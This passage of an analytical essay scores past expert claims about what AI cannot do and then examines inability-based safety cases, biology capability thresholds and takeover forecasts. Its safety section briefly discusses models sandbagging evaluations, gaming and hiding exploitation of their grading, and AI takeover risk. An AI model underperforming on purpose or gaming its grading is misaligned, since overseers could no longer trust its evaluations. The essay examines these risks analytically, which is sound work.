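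The most ambitious of these products was Facebook's M, an assistant announced in August 2015 that would buy gifts, book restaurants and arrange travel. Human staff did whatever the software could not, and Facebook planned to train the software on records of their work until it could take over. Griffith and Simonite (2018) report in *Facebook's Virtual Assistant M Is Dead. So Are Chatbots* that M reached only about 2,000 people in California, and that one person familiar with the project thought software never handled more than 30% of the requests. Facebook closed M in January 2018.

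Predictions made during the chatbot boom were completely wrong about the next few years, but the idea behind M has done better. Developers now train assistants partly on examples of people doing the work, as Facebook intended, but they start with a network that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Facebook had to teach M nearly everything from a few thousand conversations.

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then sold it as a general adviser, especially in medicine. In 2015 Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, predicted that a system like Watson would inform every decision people make. She gave no date, so her prediction can't be scored, though the product can be. MD Anderson, the University of Texas cancer centre, spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it on patients.

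Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, reports that Watson scored 90% to 96% at picking out diagnoses from medical records, but only 63% to 65% on timing, such as when a patient had received a treatment. This is the kind of reading problem Marcus and Davis described, in which the reader has to keep track of what happened and when. IBM sold most of the health business in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

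Ray Kurzweil, who bet Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, repeated that date in 2017. He expected cheaper computation to provide the necessary power and detailed brain scans to provide the design. He was right about computation, but nobody copied the design of language models from a brain. The bet has three years left, and in chats much shorter than it requires, judges have already taken models for human more often than they did real people.

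| Optimist | Date | Method | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton on common sense | About a year late on written questions, not yet right on reliability | Right about learning from text, wrong about one vector per sentence | Right that people would chat with machines as friends |
| Facebook on M | Wrong by at least five years | Right about learning from human examples, but without a pretrained network | Failed, though later assistants resemble it |
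| IBM on Watson | None given | Wrong, since later systems learned from text in a different way | Failed |
| Kurzweil on the Turing test | Not due until the end of 2029, and on course | Right about computing power, wrong about brain scans | Talk to Books, from his team at Google, was a weak one |

Kurzweil has the best record of the four on the date, but one good forecast from someone who makes so many is weak evidence of skill. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he also described the world of 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Stuart Armstrong had volunteers check about a hundred of these predictions, and they judged more than half false. Several of the false ones were about technologies that arrived a few years later, so Kurzweil often had the right idea but set the date too early, whereas the surveyed researchers set their dates for mathematics too late.

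## Which kinds of claim failed, and why

Claims also failed for reasons other than bad timing, and some kinds did much worse than others. The table covers the claims about limits from the earlier sections, plus a few by Melanie Mitchell, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller discussed below. Each claim appears once, under the kind that best fits its wording, but a claim with a split verdict counts as two. The table leaves out remarks that are too vague to classify, such as "extremely far away". A dated forecast counts as having held up if it was right to within a year or two.

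| Kind of claim | Held | Overtaken | Failed | Not scorable, or not yet due | Total | How long the true ones lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-tense claim | 10 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 30 | About 7 years (median of those since overtaken) |
| Method claim | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 12 | Still true after 6 to 11 years |
| Missing-ingredient argument | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | Still true after 8 years |
| Dated forecast | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | – |
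| Impossibility claim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Still true after 7 years |
| Job claim | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Still true after 8 and 9 years |

The median of seven years is based on the 11 overtaken claims with reasonably clear dates. It is an upper limit, because those dates mark the first good evidence that a system could do the task, and the ability may have existed earlier. Marcus's statement that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a word from its definition lasted the shortest time, less than three years. Davis and Marcus's statement about common sense lasted the longest, about eleven years.

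Nine of the 12 method claims failed. Another scorer would get somewhat different numbers, mainly by merging or splitting claims differently, but method claims would almost certainly still come out worst. Of the 28 present-tense claims that can be scored, only one failed outright (Marcus and Davis on Winograd schemas), though 17 have expired. No job claim failed, but there are only three, and they may have held partly for reasons unrelated to what software can do, such as clients wanting a person to take responsibility. The impossibility claims all come from one paper by Landgrebe and Smith, so that row is weak evidence about impossibility claims in general.

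Present-tense claims also fared differently depending on their subject. Fifteen of the 17 overtaken claims were about tasks that systems could not do. Most of the ten that still hold are about whether people can rely on a system or explain what it does.

### The missing-ingredient argument

More than half of the missing-ingredient arguments cannot be scored, which is odd for a kind of argument that sounds so definite. Written out, it goes like this:

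1. The task requires X.
2. Systems of this kind lack X.
3. So systems of this kind cannot do the task.

If a task requires X and a system lacks X, then the system can't do the task. So if the system does the task, at least one of those premises was false. It may also be that nobody has said what would count as having X, in which case the argument can't be tested.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, made the best-known version of this claim for general readers. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay that *The New York Times* had run in November 2018, Mitchell (2019) wrote that AI systems lacked the essence of human intelligence, which she described as understanding the situations we experience and grasping their meaning. The phrase "barrier of meaning" comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered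 whether AI would ever crash through it.

Her evidence was a list of errors that people would not make. Her phone transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat". Google Translate mistook a pig's pen for a writing pen. Vision programs misidentified other objects in a picture of a living room after researchers pasted in a small elephant. Programs that played a video game better than any person failed when someone changed the background colour or moved the paddle.

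The strongest version of this argument is about reliability. Mitchell granted that programs could already translate, transcribe speech and beat grandmasters. But she argued that a system without humanlike understanding will fail in strange ways when a situation differs even slightly from its training, and that people will trust it too much. This has held up. In June 2026 she made much the same case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, with newer examples. In one, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 whatever size the kiwis are, but all the models tested did substantially worse when such details were added. The best models of late 2026 are much harder to mislead with a change of wording,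 though it still happens.

Her advice about method is harder to score. She wrote that getting past the barrier would "likely require a step backward for the field", away from bigger networks and datasets and towards the study of human intelligence. The field went the other way, and systems got much better at most of the abilities she listed as part of understanding, including common sense and abstraction. She could say that they still lack *humanlike* understanding, but her essay gives no test for that apart from the absence of odd errors. If odd errors are the evidence that understanding is missing, then explaining them by missing understanding adds nothing that we could check. Mitchell (2020) was more cautious in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, writing that the lack of understanding may underlie the limits on how general and reliable AI systems are.

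Mitchell was also "certain" that two forecasts about AI would fall short. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Facebook would try to make AI better than people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years, and Shane Legg of DeepMind had predicted human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Both have fallen short, since even the leading models don't yet meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but the margin looks much smaller than a reader of her essay would have expected.

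### The octopus

The computational linguists Bender and Koller gave the most careful version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Their paper came out just after the period covered here, but it grew out of a 2018 Twitter discussion, which Julian Michael recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus*.

They define form as anything we can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of such intents, then meaning is a set of pairs,

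$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

and understanding an expression $e$ means recovering the intent $i$ behind it. They use "language model" for a system trained only to predict text. Such a system sees many members of $E$ and none of $I$, so it "cannot in principle" learn which goes with which.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. As long as A wants to chat about her day, she may not notice. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it does not know what rope or a coconut is. Then a bear chases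 A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus cannot give her any useful help.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". That claim can't be scored as worded, because a system that passes a test may not have faced a sensitive enough one. They made a more specific claim after asking GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

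This claim had failed before the paper was presented in July 2020. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) had reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, got every two-digit addition right after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Skeptics had reason to suspect memorisation. According to *A survey on GPT-3* (2022), the model got only 76.9% of these additions right without examples, and only 9.3% of five-digit additions right even with them. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models did better on numbers that appear often in text. But memorisation no longer explains much. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four open models trained only to predict text, and they got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right. Inside the models, separate pathways handled separate digit positions, which is not how a memorised list of sums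 would work.

Bender and Koller's best reply would probably draw on their discussion of programming languages. They argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to run a program, because the code doesn't show what a program does. Some colleagues objected that GitHub is full of unit tests, which specify the output code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller answered that unit tests provide a partial link to the world, but only for a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise them. Sums written out with their answers are much like unit tests, and nobody equipped GPT-3 to recognise such sums. Either such text counts as a link to the world anyway, in which case ordinary writing is full of links and the argument covers hardly any real system, or it doesn't, and a system trained on pure form learned to add.

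Samuel Bowman, a computational linguist then at New York University, thought the core argument was sound under some definitions of meaning but pointed out that it predicts little. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) wrote that a translation system could have a rich internal model of the world and use it to interpret every sentence, and would still be working "without reference to meaning" by this definition if it had built that model from text. The argument also doesn't cover systems that learn from anything besides text prediction. Developers now train chatbots on images, people's ratings and the results of running code, so a chatbot's sensible advice about bears neither confirms nor refutes the octopus story.

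People who cited the paper often missed this. One of Bowman's examples is a 2021 paper that cites Bender and Koller as showing that meaning cannot be learned from form alone, and then proposes a change to how language models learn from form.

### Which premise gave way

In the clearest cases, the critics themselves gave up the premise that the task requires the ingredient that models were said to lack. Davis and his co-authors did so for Winograd schemas. Bender and Koller did so conditionally for translation. If models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as models trained on actual translations, they would conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Today's systems don't meet that exact condition, because they have had many other kinds of training.

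This answer preserves the premise that machines lack understanding, but each task that turns out not to need understanding gives users one less reason to care whether a machine has it.

Other people think the machines have acquired understanding. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that the question depends on how a model processes information when it answers, rather than on the answer. It is sensible to look there, and researchers can now describe much of what individual neurons do, but this won't settle the matter until people agree on what kind of processing counts. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, says that language models appear to have some understanding of language. Treating understanding as a matter of degree fits the evidence better than treating it as all or nothing, as the argument does. A system with some understanding can do some of the tasks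 that require it and fail at others.

### Old failures, newer models

The arguments above had wrong premises. Many other claims failed because people generalized from a true report about one system. Bowman called this underclaiming and blamed it on his own field's reaction to hype.

One of his examples is Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, in which an added sentence misled reading comprehension systems. An award-winning 2020 paper cited it for a statement about how "current deep learning systems" behave. By then the systems were different. Bowman lists scores from 0 to 100 for the best system that Jia and Liang examined closely and for two later ones:

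| System | Ordinary test | One added sentence | Worst of several added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT, 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet, 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

The weakness remained in 2019, but the error rate had roughly halved. The 2020 paper gave no indication of this.

Part of the problem is that careful work takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. Anyone reviewing these papers will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of older ones, and may conclude that the successes aren't real. BERT scored slightly below chance on a version of the Winograd test with few training examples, while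 DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have studied with nearly the same code, scored 96%.

Some test sets also contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. That model necessarily scores zero, and similar models will do badly too, however good they are in general. Bowman calls absolute scores on these sets meaningless as measures of ability, which is a good reason to keep discounting the low scores on the hardest car wash questions.

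He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. This would have prevented most of the misleading citations he found. It takes little effort and still applies now. For example, anyone who mentions that models failed the Polish procurement exam should add that the models dated from 2025.

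### Other mistakes, some of them shared with optimists

Critics and optimists both treated passing a test as proof of the ability it was meant to measure. Levesque and colleagues thought that passing their test would show thinking, and journalists thought that a score on SQuAD showed reading. Mitchell's recent essay describes a network that classified pictures of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors tend to photograph malignant lesions next to one. She adds that exams written for people assume that the candidate hasn't memorised much of the internet. Relying on a bad test leads optimists to claim too much, but it leaves critics in a worse position, because when a system passes, they have to either concede the ability or reject the test.

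Another common mistake was to assume that AI methods would stay the same. Chollet described a network that turns an input into an output in one pass, and Marcus set generative models aside in a footnote. In *AI took a different path* (2025), a blogger graded a list of limits he wrote in 2016. He had said that AI systems were not general, and he still thinks this was true of systems that could play Go or label pictures but not both. He thinks his mistake was to assume that it would stay true until 2025.

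Optimists were more likely to infer what would happen to a job from what happened to its tasks, as Hinton did with radiologists. The Yale Review essay quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months away from doing everything software engineers do. The 12 months end in a month, and in October OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. The reverse inference is just as bad. We can learn little about how well machines translate from the fact that translators still have work.

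### How often do method claims fail?

The tally can be turned into a rough base rate for method claims, the kind with the worst record. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will go the same way as $k$ earlier ones out of $n$. It assumes that, before looking at any cases, we consider every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. With nine failures in 12 method claims, it gives

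$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{9+1}{12+2} \approx 0.71.$$

On the same assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true failure rate is between 51% and 89%. That looks like strong evidence against the next expert claim that a current method can't produce some ability.

But the rule treats the 12 claims as independent, and they are not. Marcus or Davis wrote or co-wrote seven of the nine that failed. More importantly, all nine failed because scaling, later combined with feedback, worked far better than the critics expected. If scaling had stalled in 2019, most of the nine would probably still stand, so they are closer to one failure than to nine separate ones.

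Statisticians have a formula for this. If the outcomes of any two claims have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ claims carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n = 12$ and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Nobody can measure the correlation here, so it is more useful to group the claims by what decided them. Scaled-up networks did gain the abilities that the nine claims ruled out. They did not become perfect or fully robust, which covers the method claims by Hofstadter and by Marcus in 2020. The web-mining programs of 2015 turned out to be a dead end, as Davis and Marcus suspected. This makes one failure in three, and Laplace's rule now gives

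$$\frac{1+1}{3+2} = 0.40,$$

with a 90% range from 10% to 75%. The estimate has dropped from about 70% to 40%, and the range is so wide that it rules out very little. The sample also consists mainly of famous claims, which pushes the failure rate up.

For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, so Laplace's rule gives about a 34% chance that the next one misses. These forecasts look only a year ahead and concern many different events, so they provide stronger evidence than 12 claims about neural networks.

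This suggests to me that an expert's confidence about what a method can't do deserves little weight on its own, and that no failure rate for such claims is well established. If one success explains most of the failed claims, optimists also can't conclude from the record that scaling will overcome the next obstacle.

### What the critics say in reply

Critics have good objections to some of these verdicts. One is contamination, where test problems appear in a model's training data. The Yale Review essay notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Another is the suspicion that developers patch embarrassing answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) discusses a critic named Smith, who asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 said yes, because spiral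 stairs curve outwards, and contradicted itself when he repeated the question. Within weeks of Smith publishing such examples, GPT-3 was answering the questions sensibly.

Developers can patch a model to answer questions that are already published, so the most important verdicts here rest on new material, such as the University of Tokyo's 2026 exam, the 2025 Putnam competition, unpublished Winograd sentences and proofs of open problems.

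Critics also complain that their opponents change what terms mean. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use "artificial intelligence" as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it doesn't. The complaint has some merit. In 2019 "scaling" meant larger networks and more text, but people now use it to take credit for systems that also learned from human ratings, automatic checks and running code. Critics change definitions too, and stopped treating a pass on the Turing test as evidence of intelligence at about the time machines began to pass it. Some changes of mind are reasonable, since a person can lose faith in a test after learning how systems pass it. Riley (2026) interviewed Melanie Mitchell in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, and they discussed a test of AI that both had liked but now had mixed feelings about.

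To check how much the dispute about scaling affects the tally, we can count as held the three failed method claims that the reply fits best: Chollet's on programming, and Marcus and Davis's on reading and on the need for something completely different. Six of the 12 would then have failed, and Laplace's rule would give one half. The definitions affect the tally, but even a generous scorer would find that these experts were wrong about method as often as they were right.

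The critics' best reply is that their hedged claims were accurate when they made them. The table supports this, since present-tense claims almost never failed. The errors usually came later, when someone repeated a claim without its date. Lake and Baroni, for example, were right about the networks of 2017, but a person who quoted them in 2023 as showing that neural networks can't generalize systematically would have been wrong.

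## Limit claims in today's AI safety debates

People now use claims about what AI cannot do to argue that it is safe. A developer may release a model because tests show it can't help anyone build a weapon. Some sceptics think language models will not become dangerous until someone has a new idea, and forecasters disagree about how many years are left to prepare. If one of these claims is wrong, it could do far more harm than a mistaken essay about Google Translate.

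### Too weak to be dangerous

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear plants and railways use them, and in 2024 several groups drafted versions for AI. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the simplest kind is the inability argument, which holds that a system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system would behave well even though it could cause harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers were then relying mainly on inability arguments.

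Goemans and colleagues use hacking as their example. The developer first describes who might attack which target, such as a technically minded non-expert using the model to find weaknesses in a power grid's software. It should concentrate on the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. Next it chooses proxy tasks, exercises that stand in for the real attack. In "capture the flag" exercises, for example, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer then sets a threshold score, ideally by watching people of different skill levels try the same tasks without the model. If the model can't lift a non-expert to the level of an apprentice hacker, the developer concludes that it doesn't add an unacceptable risk.

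The argument runs as follows:

1. Causing the harm requires the ability to do the proxy tasks.
2. The system can't do the proxy tasks.
3. So the system can't cause the harm.

This is the missing-ingredient argument again, with the big improvement that someone has measured whether the ingredient is missing. But the first step is still an assumption about what a task requires, and Levesque and Davis went wrong at that step with Winograd schemas. An attacker may find a route that the proxy tasks don't cover.

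The measurement can also be poor. Suppose that before the test there is a chance $q$ that the model has the dangerous ability, and that the test would reveal the ability with probability $s$ if it were there. If models without the ability always fail, the chance that a model has it despite failing is

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}.$$

With $q = 0.2$, a good test ($s = 0.9$) leaves a chance of about 2%, and a mediocre one ($s = 0.5$) leaves 11%.

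A low $s$ usually comes from poor elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't get the model's best performance. On the long commands in the SCAN benchmark, for example, better examples in the prompt took a model from usually failing to almost never failing. For the most serious risks, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools, train it on worked solutions, and keep refining the prompts until further effort stops helping. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024 but plausible for later ones. Developers may also have a motive to pick tasks their model does badly on.

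Goemans and colleagues admit that their template treats every sub-claim as simply true. Real confidence is lower, and it falls as the number of sub-claims grows. Five independent sub-claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 77% chance of all being true.

*Safety Cases* (2024) adds the easily forgotten premise that the system will stay incapable even as it learns or people modify it after release. An inability argument is therefore a claim about what a system can't do now. Claims of this kind from 2015 to 2019 were rarely wrong at the time, but most of those about tasks are no longer true.

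### Anthropic's biology thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

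Anthropic has already stopped arguing that its strongest models are safe because they can't help people make known weapons. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave such help, so it released the model with extra safeguards. It now treats these models as having CB-1 abilities and relies on filters, access controls and security.

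Anthropic still argues that Claude Mythos 5.1 lacks CB-2 capabilities, and it describes the evidence in the model's *System Card* (2026), published in September. In one test, models studied measurements of RNA sequences and then designed better sequences. Anthropic had said that an average score above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants would be notable, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it. The model also passed the mark on a second test, which involved predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble.

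Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, so it based its conclusion mostly on the judgment of people who had worked with the model. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers said it rarely proposed new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until challenged, and sometimes misreported what earlier papers had found.

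This reasoning is sensible, but the tests with thresholds set in advance no longer support it. The same has happened in AI research, where recent models beat the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill. The company therefore stopped running them and now relies largely on its staff's experience of working with the model. A test that has become too easy can't support an inability argument, but passing it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

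On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards for vetted users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The model's system card describes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a research report with its help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in the time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated small variations on existing work.

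In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and wrote of the testing, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." The worry is fair, because a user could make the discovery months after release. Anthropic partly answered it in the September card, reporting that better prompts and tools reduced the weaknesses but the shortage of ideas remained even with persistent effort.

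Changes in wording make the judgement harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help. A model that made a competent team much faster without replacing anyone might not meet the threshold.

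"Below the threshold" doesn't mean harmless. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It tightened the safeguards anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making that practice explicit by adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far models have removed particular bottlenecks. This would suit the evidence better than a single cutoff, since scores have risen gradually with each release.

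The judgement was probably right each time. But Anthropic had to renew it twice in about five months, for Mythos 5.1 and then 5.2, so it can't be relied on to last as long as the claims of 2015 to 2019 did.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence that models add little danger is a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. All participants had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

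Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, and the people using them became less convinced over time that the models helped.

This result offers little reassurance, because the tasks were too hard for the trial to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are compatible with models multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.25 to 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks put the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further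 on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result for biology tasks done on a computer, where access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible, because growing cells in a dish takes more than knowing the answer to a question.

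Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial tested mid-2025 models with users who had four hours of training in how to use them. Anyone who cites it in December 2026 as proof that AI can't help novices in the laboratory is repeating a true result without giving its date, as people did with Lake and Baroni's experiments.

### Waiting for a new idea

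The best-known sceptic about both language models and AI catastrophe is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Unlike Marcus, he has spent his career on neural networks, but he doubts that a network trained to predict text can lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed networks that learn to predict abstract representations of what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan. In 2024 he dismissed urgent talk of controlling machines much smarter than people, arguing that nobody had any idea how to design one "smarter than a house cat". He also thinks engineers will be able to build later machines around goals and guardrails they have chosen.

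Some of LeCun's supporting arguments are specific enough to test. In a 2022 podcast interview, he said that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. That claim has proved wrong, since chatbots answer such questions easily. The best ones score as well as a small group of people did on SimpleBench's questions about objects and space.

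In talks in 2023, he argued that language models go wrong unavoidably as their answers get longer. If each word has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ words is still correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If each word had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 10,000 words would almost never be right. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. Models trained with reinforcement learning notice mistakes and go back, which is partly why agents can now finish long software tasks.

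LeCun's main claim, that human-level AI needs a new idea, has not failed, since even the leading models don't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But he gives no date or test for the claim, and it resembles the method claims that did badly in the tally. The research scientist Nicholas Carlini once held a similar view. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he admits that in 2021 he was sure training on next-word prediction would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. Carlini points out that physical laws explain why building taller towers can't get us to the moon. No such law is known for language models, so the limits people propose for them are assumptions.

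Carlini suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should name a specific one in advance and agree to change their mind if a model passes it. The last candidate on Carlini's own list, and the hardest to define, was that language models can't produce new knowledge. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture passed that limit about 19 months later. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, also thought a plateau was quite possible.

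The record gives no reliable failure rate for method claims, and the range from the previous section, 10% to 75%, is very wide. For safety it may not need to be narrower. If preparing costs $C$ and being caught unprepared costs $L$, preparing is worthwhile when the chance $p$ that the claim is wrong satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Someone who thinks the loss would be at least ten times the cost should prepare anywhere in that range.

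Relying on a method claim is also risky when the claim is true. Even if Chollet was right about the networks of 2017, developers later added what those networks lacked, and the new systems learned to program. A claim that a method will not succeed "without something new" is reassuring only until someone finds the new thing. Many well-funded people are looking for it, including LeCun, who left Meta to found a company for that purpose.

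Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a sceptical case that depends much less on method. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations, laws and habits to slow AI in the same way, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what a system can do from its power to affect the world, which people can restrict. Because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it, they would put more of the defence outside the model.

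The record supports much of this. The number of American lawyers has not fallen, and hospitals are still training radiologists. In the laboratory trial, models that answer virology questions better than experts gave novices no detectable help with the full sequence of tasks.

Their argument is weaker where AI can have effects without being widely adopted. A lawyer can file a brief full of invented cases before the rest of the profession adopts chatbots, and a criminal can use AI without an institution's approval. The companies that build AI are also the quickest to use it. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. One condition of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a dramatic acceleration. In its September card, the company said this condition had not been met because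 it saw no sustained doubling caused by AI. Mowshowitz strongly objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. With estimates this close to two, the decision depends on how the speedup is measured.

### Three forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, revised his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics.

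Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil defended the slower forecast in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029.

The two forecasts are closer than the dates 2030 and 2040 suggest, because matching experts and automating all work are different events. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected machines to do every occupation many decades after they could do every task. Erdil's own numbers are also a reason to prepare before the median date, as a government would if it heard there was a one in five chance of a flood within about two years.

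Past forecasts are a reason to give Patel's argument some weight. AI reached the 2016 survey's milestone for publishable theorems decades earlier than forecast, and even experts asked in late 2025 underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. But proofs are unusually easy to check, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker for such designs. AI research lies in between, since some experiments give a numerical result, but many questions about which experiment to run can't be settled that way.

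Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, was the most alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

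This warning will be hard to score. "High" could mean 10% or 60%, and even a number would not help much. Suppose that one person puts the risk at 30% and another at 1%, and we think they are equally likely to be right. If three years pass without a takeover, the evidence favours the second person by only

$$\frac{0.99}{0.70} \approx 1.4$$

to one. If a takeover does happen, the score will no longer matter to anyone. The claim about training can be tested much sooner, by checking whether newer models game their grading more often and hide it better. Christiano's warning would be easier to use if he attached results of that kind to it.

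### The wrong comparison?

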